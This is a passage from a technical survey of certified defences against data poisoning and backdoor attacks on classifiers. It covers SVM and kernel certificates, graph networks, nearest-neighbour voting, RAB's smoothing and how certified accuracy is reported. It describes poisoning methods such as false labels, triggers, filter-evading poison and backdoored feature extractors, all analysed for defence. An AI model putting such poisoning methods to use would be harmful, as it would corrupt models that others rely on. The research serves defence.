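| Assumptions about training | Fixed starting parameters, order and settings | Fixed starting parameters, order and settings | Random batches, limited gradients and added noise |
| Training runs | One | One, plus a long search | Many |
| Largest tests | Small networks, or the last layers of larger ones | Linear models with up to 320 training examples | Image classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
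| What the certificate covers | The trained model | The trained model | The most likely answer across runs |
| Trigger on the test input | Tested | Possible but not tested | Tested, with noise on the test image |

Only the first two approaches certify the model the defender would deploy. Interval bounds can do this without changing the training if the attacker can make only limited changes to each example. If the attacker can replace examples freely, the defender has to deploy a model trained with clipped gradients. In the retinal test, when the attacker could change both images and labels, raising the clipping limit could improve certified accuracy but made the model less accurate without an attack. Even without clipping, the defender may have to use fewer passes over the data and larger batches to keep the intervals narrow.

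For now, interval bounds are most practical for fine-tuning the last layers of a network whose earlier layers come from a trusted source. Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining interval bounds with voting among models trained on separate parts of the data. An attacker might then need several corrupted examples to switch one vote, as in the exact certificate for false labels described earlier. However, each part would allow only small batches, where interval bounds are weakest.

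## Certifying a support vector machine

Interval bounds on a network's parameters widen with each training step, because the calculation has to follow the whole run. For a support vector machine (SVM), the defender doesn't have to follow the run. Training an SVM is a convex problem, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. The trained model therefore depends only on the data and the settings, not on the starting point, the order of the examples or the number of steps.

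### What the solution depends on

An SVM gives an input x a score f(x) and predicts +1 or −1 according to the score's sign. In a linear SVM, f(x) = w·x, and training finds the weights w that minimise

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i)),

where y_i is the label of example i. The second term adds up the hinge loss, which is zero for an example that scores at least 1 on the correct side and grows steadily below that. The setting C determines how heavily the loss counts.

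The solution always has the form

f(x) = Σ α_i y_i Q(x_i, x),

where the kernel Q measures the similarity of two inputs (for a linear SVM, it is their inner product). Each α_i is between 0 and C and must match the example's own score.

| Score on the correct side, y_i f(x_i) | α_i |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | 0 |
| Exactly 1 | Between 0 and C |
| Below 1 | C |

The support vectors are the examples with α_i above 0. The table lists the optimality conditions. Any α that satisfies these conditions for every example solves the training problem, so a defender can describe the trained model with equations alone.

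The term ½‖w‖² also limits how far an attacker can move the weights. If no example has an L2 norm above B, replacing one moves w by at most 2CB, because each example contributes at most CB to the gradient of the training objective and the gradient of ½‖w‖² changes in proportion to the distance w moves. Therefore, m replacements cannot change the prediction at x if |f(x)| is greater than 2CBm‖x‖.

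Suppose there are ten examples with x = 1 and label +1, as in the earlier interval example, and C = 0.05. Training gives w = 0.5. Each false label lowers w by 0.1, which is exactly the limit, so the prediction for x = 1 stays +1 with up to four false labels. On real images the limit is usually loose, because it assumes that every replaced example shifts w directly against the test input. An ordinary neural network has no such simple limit, since a small change in its data can lead training to a different solution.

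### A limit on average error after filtering

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) uses convexity to bound the average loss of an SVM trained on filtered data. The attacker adds εn examples to n clean ones and can choose any features and labels. The defender deletes outliers using the sphere filter described earlier and a slab filter, then trains on the rest. The slab filter measures each example's position along the line between the two class centres and deletes examples too far from their own class's centre.

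To see how the bound works, compare the trained model with any fixed model θ. Training minimises the total loss, so the trained model's total cannot be higher than θ's. Against a fixed θ, the most damaging attack puts every poisoned example at the single point that passes the filter and has the highest loss. The trained model's average loss on the clean data is therefore at most

U(θ) = (average clean loss of θ) + ε · (highest loss of θ at any point that passes the filter).

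If these losses are 0.02 and 0.2, and ε is 30%, the limit is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the model can misclassify at most 8% of the clean examples. Steinhardt and colleagues find a θ with a low U by repeatedly adding the worst point for the current θ and then updating θ. The added points also form a real attack, which came close to the bound on the image datasets.

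The bound on test error is approximate because deriving it from training examples requires assuming that average losses on training and test data are nearly equal and that the filter removes no clean examples that matter.

The team ran its tests on two datasets, MNIST-17 and Dogfish. Dogfish has 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, and a pretrained network reduced each image to 2,048 features. The team first assumed that the filter knew the true class centres. With 30% poisoned data, the bound on test error was 7% for MNIST-17 and 10% for Dogfish. None of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4%.

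A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that may already contain poison. The attacker can then shift an estimated centre, which rotates the slab and lets distant poisoned examples through. At 30% poisoning, such attacks raised test error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-17 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. With at most 5% poisoned data, the computed worst-case training loss on MNIST-17 stayed at or below 0.12. That calculation tries random ways of distributing the poison among a few points, so it could miss the worst distribution. Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks rigorous guarantees.

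Text was harder to protect. On a set of film reviews described by 89,527 word features, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter knew the true centres. The many irrelevant words let the attacker do damage while keeping the poisoned points near a centre. The effect of later attacks by Koh and colleagues also varied between datasets. One raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% but had little effect on MNIST-17.

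This method limits the average error on clean test inputs, but does not certify individual predictions or cover inputs that contain a trigger. An SVM that misclassified every triggered image of a 7 could still satisfy the 7% limit, because the test set contains no triggered images. The defender also has to run the calculation on clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend the method for comparing defences at the design stage.

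### Voting over SVMs trained on noisy data

RAB can certify individual SVM predictions without modification, because its Theorem 1 holds for any training algorithm. The published version of the paper by Weber and colleagues includes experiments on SVMs.

The certificate uses only the vote shares, so the SVM's optimality conditions do not improve it. The same votes give the same radius as for networks, and the guarantee has the same gaps. However, a linear SVM takes much less computation to train than a network, which makes it more practical to collect a large number of votes.

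### Putting the optimality conditions into a program

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) uses the conditions directly to certify a single SVM. Its method, QPCert, covers clean-label attacks. The attacker may change the features of certain training examples, each by at most δ in the L1, L2 or L-infinity norm. In a backdoor attack, the attacker may also change the test input by up to δ.

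Consider a test input t that the clean SVM assigns to +1. The defender wants to know the lowest score that t could have after any allowed attack. This is a nested problem, because each attack the defender considers has its own training problem inside it. Gosch and colleagues remove the nesting in four steps:

1. Replace training with its optimality conditions. For each example, write y_i f(x_i) = 1 + u_i − v_i, where u_i is the amount by which the score exceeds 1 and v_i is the amount by which it falls short. The conditions in the table then become u_i α_i = 0 and v_i (C − α_i) = 0.
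2. Turn each of these products into a choice. A variable s_i is either 0 or 1, and the constraints u_i ≤ M s_i and α_i ≤ C(1 − s_i) force either u_i or α_i to be zero. A second variable does the same for v_i. The constant M must be large enough not to exclude the worst attack, and the paper derives safe values.
3. Find the lowest and highest possible value of each kernel entry. The features affect the SVM only through these entries. With an L-infinity limit, for example, changing x_i alters its inner product with an unchanged x_j by at most δ‖x_j‖₁.
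4. Replace each product α_j Q_ij with a new variable that must lie between α_j times the lowest value of Q_ij and α_j times the highest.

Every constraint is now linear, except that some variables must be 0 or 1, so a solver can minimise the score of t as a mixed-integer linear program. If the minimum is above zero, the prediction is certified. The program has two binary variables for each labelled training example, however long training would take, whereas the exact method for gradient training needs new variables at every training step.

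The fourth step makes the certificate conservative. Suppose the training set is a single example, x = 1 with label +1, C is 2, and the test input is also 1. The attacker may change the training example by 0.2. The trained weight is 1/x, so the test score can fall from 1 to 1/1.2 = 0.83. In the program, the example's kernel value with itself can rise to 1.44, which lowers α to 0.69. Its kernel value with the test input can fall to 0.8, so the computed minimum is 0.69 × 0.8 = 0.56. No attack can reach this minimum, because the first kernel value requires x = 1.2 and the second requires x = 0.8.

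If the attacker may also change the test input by 0.2, the true minimum is 0.67 and the computed one is 0.39. Both are positive, so the defender can still certify the prediction against the backdoor.

QPCert's budget is a fixed set of training examples rather than any m of them. The defender specifies which examples are verified as clean, and the certificate allows for changes to all the others at once. A defender who believes that 10% of the data is poisoned, but doesn't know which 10%, has to treat every example as unverified. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that this can be too pessimistic.

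### Exact certificates for false labels

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, removed the approximation for attackers who change only labels. The kernel entries are then fixed, and the difficult products are between α_i and a label ỹ_i that is either +1 or −1. Linear constraints can express such a product exactly. If z_i stands for α_i ỹ_i, the constraints are

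−α_i ≤ z_i ≤ α_i and α_i − C(1 − ỹ_i) ≤ z_i ≤ C(1 + ỹ_i) − α_i.

The constraints force z_i = α_i when ỹ_i is +1 and z_i = −α_i when it is −1. The other products in the program work the same way. If the solver finishes, it either certifies the prediction or finds a set of false labels that changes it. The method works for any kernel, including the linear kernel, and needs three binary variables per label.

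The team also compute a collective certificate, which, like the exact method for gradient training, assumes a single attack on the whole test set. The solver finds the largest number of predictions that one set of false labels can change.

### From kernels to wide neural networks

Some neural networks are equivalent to SVMs. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of two inputs measures how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. It is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the parameters, taken at each input, averaged over the random starting parameters.

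For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, let s_ij = x_i·x_j + 1 and z = s_ij / √(s_ii s_jj). The kernel is

Q_ij = s_ij · κ₀(z) + √(s_ii s_jj) · κ₁(z),

with κ₀(z) = (π − arccos z)/π and κ₁(z) = (z(π − arccos z) + √(1 − z²))/π.

The wider the layers, the less this kernel changes during training. In the limit of infinite width it is constant, and a network trained with the hinge loss makes the same predictions as an SVM with the NTK as its kernel. The defender can therefore use the NTK in either program to obtain a certificate for the infinitely wide network.

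### Tests on graphs

Both teams tested graph neural networks on data such as scientific papers linked by citations. The method suits this data because the size of the program depends on the number of labelled examples, which is small in these datasets.

| Dataset | Items | Classes | Labelled items in the QPCert tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-MLb (papers) | 1,235 | 2 | 20 |
| WikiCSb (Wikipedia articles) | 4,660 | 2 | 20 |
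| Synthetic graphs | 200 | 2 | 80 |

Gosch and colleagues obtained useful certificates on Cora-MLb and WikiCSb even when the attacker could slightly change all 20 labelled items. A defence that guards against arbitrary changes could not certify anything in that case, because the attacker would control the whole labelled set.

In one backdoor test on Cora-MLb, the attacker could change 10% of the unlabelled items as well as the test item. Unlabelled items can affect a graph network's training because the network combines each item's features with those of its neighbours. The attack could not affect the training of an ordinary network, which ignores the links between items, but most of the graph networks still had higher certified accuracy.

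The team also ran strong attacks to see how conservative the certificates were. For small changes, the certified accuracy was close to the accuracy under attack, but the gap widened as δ grew. Certifying one item usually took a few seconds to a minute on one processor. On the full Cora-ML dataset, with seven classes, it took up to ten hours, and the certificates covered smaller changes.

The label experiments show how much damage a few false labels can do. The next table gives the collective results on Cora-MLb with 20 labels, for 50 randomly chosen test items. The percentages are certified rates, which count a prediction whether or not it is correct.

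| Model | 1 false label | 2 false labels | 3 false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN (a standard graph network) | 86.4% | 55.6% | 46.8% |
| SGC (a GCN without ReLU) | 88.8% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| Ordinary network without links | 66.0% | 44.0% | 40.0% |

The results varied by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points between repetitions, so the differences between GCN and SGC on this dataset could be due to chance. The certified rates of several models hardly fell as the number of false labels rose from three to six, and Sabanayagam and colleagues do not know why.

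Certified accuracy was much lower when the attacker could choose different false labels for each test item. With one false label, it was 79% for the best graph network, 53% for another and 23% for the ordinary network. A classifier that always predicts the more common class would reach at least 50%, so only the 79% result is clearly useful. With four false labels, none of the models had any certified predictions.

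Tasks with more classes are harder to certify. On Citeseer, a set of papers in six classes with 120 labels, a GCN was 66% accurate without an attack. Its certified accuracy was 10.7% against one false label and zero against two. For SGC, the figures were 65.3%, 35.3% and 9.3%. Because these certificates are exact, the low figures reflect attacks that would succeed against the kernel SVM.

Neither program covers an attacker who adds or removes links. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* handles such attacks by dividing the links into parts and predicting missing ones. Its minimum standard is a network that ignores links, which no change to the links can affect. PGNNCert, an earlier partition method, fell below that standard, but the version with link prediction did better.

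### How far this holds for real networks

All the QPCert and label results above are for SVMs with an NTK, which represent networks of infinite width. The scores of a finite-width network differ from the SVM's by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w, where w is the number of neurons in the network's narrowest layer. This theoretical bound holds with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows.

The constant of proportionality is unknown. Sabanayagam and colleagues explain that NTK research has mostly aimed to show that the difference shrinks, and has not worked out the constants. They also find that the limit can grow quickly with the number of layers.

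The constant makes a large difference in practice. Suppose the program proves that a test score cannot fall below 0.1. The certificate then carries over to a real network only if the network's scores differ from the SVM's by less than 0.1. Layers of about 8,000 neurons would be wide enough if the constant were 1, but they would need about 2 million if it were 10. A defender therefore cannot currently tell whether a particular network is covered.

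The equivalence also assumes that the network has a linear output layer and a particular scaling of its initial parameters, and that it is trained with the hinge loss until it converges. The proof does not cover a network trained with another loss or stopped early, however wide it is. A defender who needs the guarantee can avoid these conditions by deploying the kernel SVM itself, for which the certificate is deterministic.

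### Size and remaining gaps

The main obstacle to using these programs on images is the number of training examples. The solver's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables. For MNIST-17, which has 13,007 labels, the exact label program would have 39,021 binary variables and about 169 million variables to represent products. The multi-class version has 3Km + K − 1 binary variables for K classes and m labels, or about 1.8 million for the full MNIST training set.

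Small fine-tuning sets are more realistic. The sample of 60 digits in RAB's protocol would need 1,809 binary variables, fewer than the 2,165 for Citeseer, but neither team tried this. The difficulty also depends on the data and on C. On Cora-ML, larger values of C made the exact program too slow.

For such cases, Sabanayagam and colleagues offer a faster certificate that treats each class separately. It allows for an attacker who can choose different false labels for each class's classifier, so it can fail to certify some safe predictions. On Citeseer, its certified accuracy was at most 0.6 percentage points below the exact result. On Cora-ML, it took about 20 minutes per item on average and up to six hours in rare cases.

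Another way to keep each program small is to divide the data among several models, as in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*.

Neither program covers a dirty-label backdoor attack, such as Gu and colleagues' attack on the digits. QPCert allows changes to the training features and the test input but keeps the labels fixed, while the exact method allows only false labels. A single program could probably allow both false labels and bounded feature changes, but it would have to keep QPCert's approximation of the kernel and would not be exact.

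## Certifying a nearest-neighbour classifier

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier predicts by majority vote among the labels of the k nearest training examples, so a defender can compute a certificate from the vote count alone. This avoids two problems with the programs that certify support vector machines, which grow with every labelled training example and do not cover an attacker who changes both images and labels.

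Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, derived this certificate and found that on images it beat voting over neural networks. Weber and colleagues instead applied RAB to nearest neighbours, but could certify almost nothing on images. They added Gaussian noise to the stored examples and calculated the vote probabilities exactly.

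### Counting the neighbours' votes

Suppose k is 100, and 70 of a test image's neighbours vote for "7" and 30 for "1". If the attacker deletes one of these neighbours, the 101st nearest example takes its place. If the attacker inserts a new example close to the test image, the farthest of the 100 drops out. Replacing an example also changes at most one of the 100 neighbours.

As in the earlier 70–30 vote among models, each exchange reduces the lead by at most two, so "7" stays ahead after 19 changed examples. After 20, there may be a tie. In general, if the top class has s_a votes and the runner-up has s_b, the prediction survives

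r = ⌈(s_a − s_b + t)/2⌉ − 1

changed examples, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and t is 1 if the top class would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one. In the example, r is 19 or 20.

The attacker may change each of these examples in any way, including its label. The same 70–30 vote among networks trained on separate parts of the data, divided by hashing, would survive only nine replacements, because each replacement can affect two networks. If the attacker could only insert examples, both methods would survive 19 insertions.

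The certificate is also exact for replacements. If "1" wins ties, an attacker who relabels 20 neighbours from "7" to "1" changes the prediction, so no method could certify 20 changes for this vote.

The proof needs a fixed rule for choosing between examples at the same distance from the test image. If the classifier chose at random, the image's neighbours could change even without an attack. Jia and colleagues suggest ranking the examples by a hash of their features and label, so that poisoned examples cannot affect the order of the clean ones.

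The method uses no training or random sampling, so the certificate has no error probability and the defender can use the same stored examples for any number of predictions. However, k has to be large to tolerate many changed examples. With k = 5, even a unanimous vote tolerates only two. With k = 5,000, it tolerates about 2,500, but many of the 5,000 neighbours may look little like the test image. Jia and colleagues tested k = 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000. The smaller values gave higher accuracy without an attack, but their certified accuracy fell faster as the number of poisoned examples rose.

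### Voting within a fixed radius

In a radius-nearest-neighbour classifier, every training example within a fixed distance of the test input votes on its label. An image in a crowded region may receive thousands of votes, while an unusual one may receive only a few and therefore have a small certificate.

The formula for r is the same, because one replacement can still remove a vote for the top class and add one for the runner-up. However, an inserted example no longer pushes out an existing neighbour. If the count is 70 to 30 and the attacker can only insert examples, each insertion reduces the lead by one instead of two, so the prediction survives 39 insertions. This is useful against attacks like the one by Gu and colleagues, who added poisoned copies and kept the originals. The published formula does not reflect this advantage because it allows for replacements.

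### Certifying several test images together

The radius variant also allows a stronger guarantee for a whole test set, because the attacker has to choose one poisoned training set for all the test images, as in the exact methods for gradient training and for false labels.

Suppose the classifier correctly labels three test images "7", "1" and "4", with leads of 40, 34 and 30 votes. The attacker can replace 25 training examples and needs only a tie to change a prediction. None of the three images has a certificate on its own, because the first tolerates only 19 replacements and the others tolerate fewer.

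Jia and colleagues consider the insertions and removals in these 25 replacements separately. The inserted examples can add at most 25 votes to the runner-up for each image. To overturn the "7", the attacker must therefore also remove at least 40 − 25 = 15 neighbours labelled "7". For the other two images, the attacker must remove at least nine neighbours labelled "1" and five labelled "4". Each removed example has only one label, so it counts towards only one of these totals. Overturning all three predictions would require at least 15 + 9 + 5 = 29 removals, but the attacker can make only 25. At least one prediction must therefore stay unchanged, so the certified accuracy for the group is at least one third instead of zero.

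This argument fails for k-nearest neighbours, because an inserted example pushes out an existing neighbour. One insertion could therefore reduce the votes for the predicted label by one on each of several test images, even if the attacker removes no training examples.

The images in a group must all have different predicted labels, so a group can have at most ten images on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Any grouping gives a valid bound, but some bounds are better. Jia and colleagues set aside the images that already have their own certificate and those that grouping cannot help, because 25 insertions alone would overturn them. They then build each group by taking the remaining image with the largest lead from each predicted class. This gave higher certified accuracy than random grouping.

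Joint certification is useful for reporting how accurate a classifier remains under attack, but it does not identify which predictions in a group survive. A defender deciding whether to trust the prediction for one image therefore still needs an individual certificate.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Jia and colleagues used the full training sets and described each image by a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which records the directions of edges in each small area. They measured the distance between two images as the sum of the absolute differences between their features. They set k to 5,000 on both datasets and the radius to 4 on MNIST and 21 on CIFAR-10.

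They compared both classifiers with bagging and Deep Partition Aggregation, choosing settings that gave all four methods similar accuracy without an attack. These settings also limit how many replaced images each method can certify against when its vote is unanimous.

| Method | MNIST setting | Limit | CIFAR-10 setting | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | k = 5,000 | 2,500 | k = 5,000 | 2,500 |
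| Bagging, 1,000 networks | 20 images per sample | About 2,000 | 300 images per sample | About 110 |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | 2,500 parts | 625 | 500 parts | 125 |

The radius variant has no fixed limit, because the number of voters differs between images. On CIFAR-10, k-nearest neighbours could reach its limit only if all 5,000 training images of a class were closer to the test image than any image from the other nine classes.

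Both nearest-neighbour classifiers had higher certified accuracy than the two network methods. With 1,000 poisoned images on MNIST, the radius variant's certified accuracy was 22.9 percentage points higher than bagging's and 40.8 points higher than Deep Partition Aggregation's. Joint certification accounted for 15.1 points of the radius variant's certified accuracy.

These differences are enough to work out the certified accuracies. With 2,500 parts, Deep Partition Aggregation cannot certify any prediction against 1,000 replacements, so its certified accuracy is zero.

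| Method, with 1,000 poisoned MNIST images | Implied certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radius-nearest neighbours, certified jointly | 40.8% |
| Radius-nearest neighbours, certified individually | 25.7% |
| Bagging | 17.9% |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | 0% |

Bagging and Deep Partition Aggregation have only individual certificates in this comparison. When only individual certificates are compared, the nearest-neighbour classifier leads bagging by 7.8 points, about a third of the published difference. Its lead over Deep Partition Aggregation also depends on which changes the attacker can make. If the attacker can only insert examples, Deep Partition Aggregation with 2,500 parts could certify up to 1,250 insertions, so its certified accuracy at 1,000 might not be zero.

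The choice of features affected certified accuracy more than the choice of voting method. On CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues replaced HOG with CLIP, a network that other researchers had trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. This raised the certified accuracy of k-nearest neighbours at 500 poisoned images by 43.0 percentage points. CLIP places images with similar content close together, so more of the 5,000 neighbours belong to the correct class.

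### Features from a poisoned source

The certificate assumes that changing one training example leaves the distances from the test input to all the others unchanged. HOG meets this condition because it is a fixed formula with no learned parameters. Jia and colleagues chose it over a pretrained network because an attacker might have poisoned the network. In the CLIP experiment, they assumed that CLIP had not been poisoned.

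As with shared features in partition voting, the proof fails if the defender trains the feature extractor on the stored data, because one poisoned image could then replace all 100 neighbours. Simpler steps can cause the same problem, such as scaling each feature by its average over the training set or choosing k by testing on the training data. The defender can avoid it by fixing these choices in advance, using data the attacker cannot change.

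The certificate does not cover a backdoor in a pretrained feature extractor. *BadEncoder*, a later paper by members of the same team, describes attacks that plant one. Suppose the extractor gives every image with a certain trigger the features of a typical 1. The neighbours of a triggered 7 would then be genuine, correctly labelled 1s, and the vote for "1" might be unanimous. The defender would obtain a certificate close to the maximum for a wrong answer. That certificate would still be correct, because changing the stored examples could not easily alter the prediction.

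A large certified radius is therefore not evidence that the extractor is clean, so the defender still has to trust its source, as with RAB's pretrained weights.

### Inputs that carry a trigger

For their backdoor tests, Jia and colleagues placed a white square (5 × 5 pixels on MNIST, 10 × 10 on CIFAR-10) in the bottom right corner of each test image, then counted the votes on each triggered image. These counts give the guarantee described earlier for a fixed input and any limited number of corrupted training examples.

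The trigger could still change the answer by itself, for instance if a larger pattern moved a 7 into a region where most of the clean neighbours are 1s. Certified accuracy was similar with and without the white squares, which Jia and colleagues attribute to the squares not changing a clean classifier's predictions. This was observed for these squares on these datasets and is not guaranteed for other triggers.

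The radius variant could also cover the trigger, although Jia and colleagues did not try this. If a trigger moves an image's features by at most 0.5, the image's distance to each training example changes by at most 0.5. With a radius of 4, all the examples within 3.5 of the clean image still vote after the attacker adds the trigger, and no example beyond 4.5 can vote. Suppose 60 examples labelled "7" are within 3.5 and 36 labelled "1" are within 4.5. The lead for "7" is at least 24 for any such trigger, so the prediction stays the same even if the attacker also replaces up to 11 training examples. With more than two classes, the defender would repeat the count for each rival class and take the smallest result.

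This would be the joint guarantee for changes to the training set and test image together, including false labels. The defender loses the votes between the two distances, since they must be counted against the predicted class. The guarantee also requires a limit on how much the features can change, which is easier to derive for HOG than for a large network.

### Computing RAB's votes exactly

For a nearest-neighbour classifier, the defender can calculate RAB's vote probabilities directly, because the noise affects the prediction only through the distances, whereas for a neural network the defender has to estimate them by training many models.

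The defender adds Gaussian noise with variance σ² to each pixel of a training image x_i, which has d pixels. The squared distance from the noisy image to a test image x, divided by σ², then follows a non-central chi-square distribution. This distribution depends only on d and on the squared distance before the noise, divided by σ². Weber and colleagues sort the possible squared distances into L levels, from nearest to farthest. They treat images at the same level as equally close and break ties in favour of the one that comes first in the training set. An early version of the RAB experiments used 200 levels.

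The simplest case is K = 1, where the nearest training example determines the predicted label. In an invented illustration with three levels, the stored images have the following probabilities.

| Image | Label | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Image 2 is the nearest if image 1 is at a farther level and image 3 is not at a nearer one. If image 2 is near, the probability is 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.15. If it is in the middle, the probability is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.064. If it is far, the probability is zero because image 1 cannot be farther. The total probability of the answer "1" is 0.214, which leaves 0.786 for "7". The RAB formula gives a certified radius of 0.79σ, with no deduction for sampling error.

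With n stored images, the same calculation for image i at level l is

p_i(l) × ∏ P(image j is farther than l) × ∏ P(image j is at l or farther),

where the first product covers the images numbered below i and the second covers those numbered above it. Neighbouring values of i share almost all their factors, so a defender can compute the products in one pass forwards and one backwards through the data. The running time is therefore proportional to n × L.

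### Counting with more than one neighbour

For K = 3, the defender needs the probability of every possible vote count, such as two votes for "7" and one for "1". Weber and colleagues divide each count into separate cases according to which image is the third nearest and its level. In this example, if the third-nearest image is a 7, then exactly one other 7, exactly one 1 and no images of any other class must be closer.

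The defender finds these probabilities one class at a time. Let a_j be the probability that image j is closer than the third-nearest image, and let P_j(r) be the probability that exactly r of the first j images in the class are closer. Then

P_j(r) = a_j · P_{j−1}(r − 1) + (1 − a_j) · P_{j−1}(r).

The noise on each image is independent, so the defender multiplies the results for the different classes by the probability that the third-nearest image is at the chosen level. The defender then adds the results for all the cases to get the probability of that vote count, and adds the probabilities of all the counts in which "7" wins to get the vote probability for "7".

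Weber and colleagues put the running time at the order of K^(2+C) · n² · L · C, where C is the number of classes. This is an upper limit, and the actual number of steps can be much smaller. With K = 3 and ten classes, K^C is 59,049, but the votes can be divided among the classes in only 220 ways. Storing the values of P_j(r) instead of recomputing them for each image also reduces the factor n² to n. The method is still practical only for small K. With the K = 5,000 used in Jia and colleagues' experiments, there would be far too many possible vote counts.

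Exact probabilities also mean that the number of models no longer limits the radius. When 1,000 networks all agree, the radius is at most 2.46σ, but an exact probability of 99.999% gives 4.26σ.

Like RAB's guarantee for networks, this one does not cover the false labels or the trigger on the test image. Adding noise to the test image would not easily extend the guarantee to the trigger, because that noise would affect every distance at once and the images would no longer be independent.

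If the training set is small, a certificate can cover the trigger on the test image in another way. A nearest-neighbour classifier uses only the differences between the test image and the stored images, so adding a trigger to the test image has the same effect as subtracting it from every stored image. The subtraction cancels the trigger in any stored image to which the attacker has already added it. If six of 60 stored images carry a trigger of L2 size 0.1, the combined change is 0.1 × √54 = 0.73. A certified radius above 0.73 would then cover the trigger on the test image, though still not the false labels. With 60,000 stored images, the combined change would be about 24, which is too large to be useful.

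### RAB's nearest-neighbour results

Weber and colleagues set K = 3 and followed the same protocol as for neural networks, again scoring only triggered inputs that had fooled the undefended classifier. The image classifiers compared raw pixels.

| Dataset | Training examples | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spambase | About 46 | 33–42% |
| MNIST | 60 | 0.8–1.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1.6–1.8% |

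With neural networks, RAB certified about 24% on both image datasets under this protocol. The nearest-neighbour figures for images are well below the roughly 10% that a classifier would probably score by always giving the same answer, so these certificates have no practical value. The Spambase figures are much higher, but a classifier that always gave the same answer would still do better if half the selected emails were spam.

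Certifying the 10,000 MNIST test images at 2.5 seconds each would take about seven hours, but the defender would not have to train any models.

The early version of the paper reported much higher figures for Spambase. It used K = 1, trained on 80% of the emails (about 3,680) and did not restrict the scores to inputs that had fooled an undefended classifier. With σ = 1 and a trigger of size 0.1 in 2% of the training emails, certified accuracy was 85% at the smallest radius and 66% at the largest. Most of these radii were too small to cover the attack, whose combined size was about 0.86, but the figures still suggest that the choice of training set and test inputs strongly affects the result. The early figures for MNIST and CIFAR can't be used for this comparison because they are identical to those for networks trained with differential privacy, presumably because of a copying error.

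### Why the two papers disagree

Jia and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour classifiers performed well on MNIST and CIFAR-10, while Weber and colleagues found that they performed poorly on both. The two sets of experiments have little in common beyond the dataset names.

| | Jia and colleagues | Weber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Number of training examples changed in any way | Combined L2 size of the changes to the images |
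| False labels | Covered | Not covered |
| Features | HOG or CLIP | Raw pixels |
| Training images | 60,000 or 50,000 | 60 or 50 |
| Voters | 5,000, or all within a radius | 3 |
| Trigger | White square | L2 size 0.1 |
| Test images scored | The whole test set | Only triggered images that fooled the undefended classifier |

The choice of test images may explain most of the low scores. A trigger of size 0.1 changes the distance between two images by at most 0.1, whereas two digits that differ completely in 25 pixels are 5 apart, so the trigger will rarely change which stored images are nearest. Most of the errors that Weber and colleagues selected probably came from false labels or from having only about six examples of each digit. Adding noise fixes neither problem, so the smoothed classifier probably gives the same wrong answer for most of these images, and wrong answers do not count towards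 certified accuracy.

The training samples would also be too small for the method of Jia and colleagues. With three neighbours voting, it could tolerate at most one changed example. Tolerating six, which is 10% of the MNIST sample, would require the top class to lead by at least 12 votes, but no class in the sample has that many images. The method would therefore need a larger training set as well as a larger k.

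The choice of features also matters, particularly on CIFAR-10. Two photographs can be close in raw pixels because both have a blue background, even if one shows a bird and the other an aeroplane. HOG features represent edges instead, and CLIP features represent the content of the image.

Neither budget includes the other. A RAB certificate can cover a tiny change to every training image, which is more changed examples than the vote could tolerate. Replacing one training image with a completely different one is the smallest possible attack under Jia and colleagues' budget, but it can easily exceed RAB's radius.

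Jia and colleagues tested the effects of the features and of k separately, but neither paper compares the two set-ups directly, so it is unknown how much each difference contributes to the gap. The built-in vote is the better starting point for a defender with a large image collection and features from a trusted source, because it covers false labels and takes little more computation than the prediction itself. RAB's exact method is better suited to small datasets where an attacker might slightly alter many examples, provided the defender has another way to check the labels.

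## Computing and reporting certified accuracy

Weber and colleagues scored their nearest-neighbour classifiers only on triggered inputs that had fooled an undefended classifier, while Jia and colleagues scored the whole test set. Both teams called the result certified accuracy. A reader comparing two such figures needs to know which inputs and budget each team used and how it treated abstentions.

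### From certificates to a percentage

A defender computes certified accuracy in four steps:

1. Fix the attack budget before looking at any results.
2. Run the defence on every test input and record the answer, the certified radius and any abstention.
3. Count the inputs for which the answer is correct and the certificate covers the budget.
4. Divide by the number of inputs tested, including those on which the defence abstained.

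Weber and colleagues write this as

certified accuracy = (1/n) · |{x_i : R_i > ‖δ‖ and ŷ_i = y_i}|,

where n is the number of test inputs, R_i is the certified radius for input x_i, ŷ_i is the model's answer and y_i is the true class. The outer bars mean "the number of". The trigger has L2 size ‖δ‖. If r training images carry it and R_i limits the combined change, the defender should compare R_i with √r · ‖δ‖ instead.

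Here are some invented results for ten digits, using RAB with σ = 0.5 and 1,000 networks. For the last image, "6" received the most votes but too few to prove a majority.

| True digit | Answer | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 6 | None | None |
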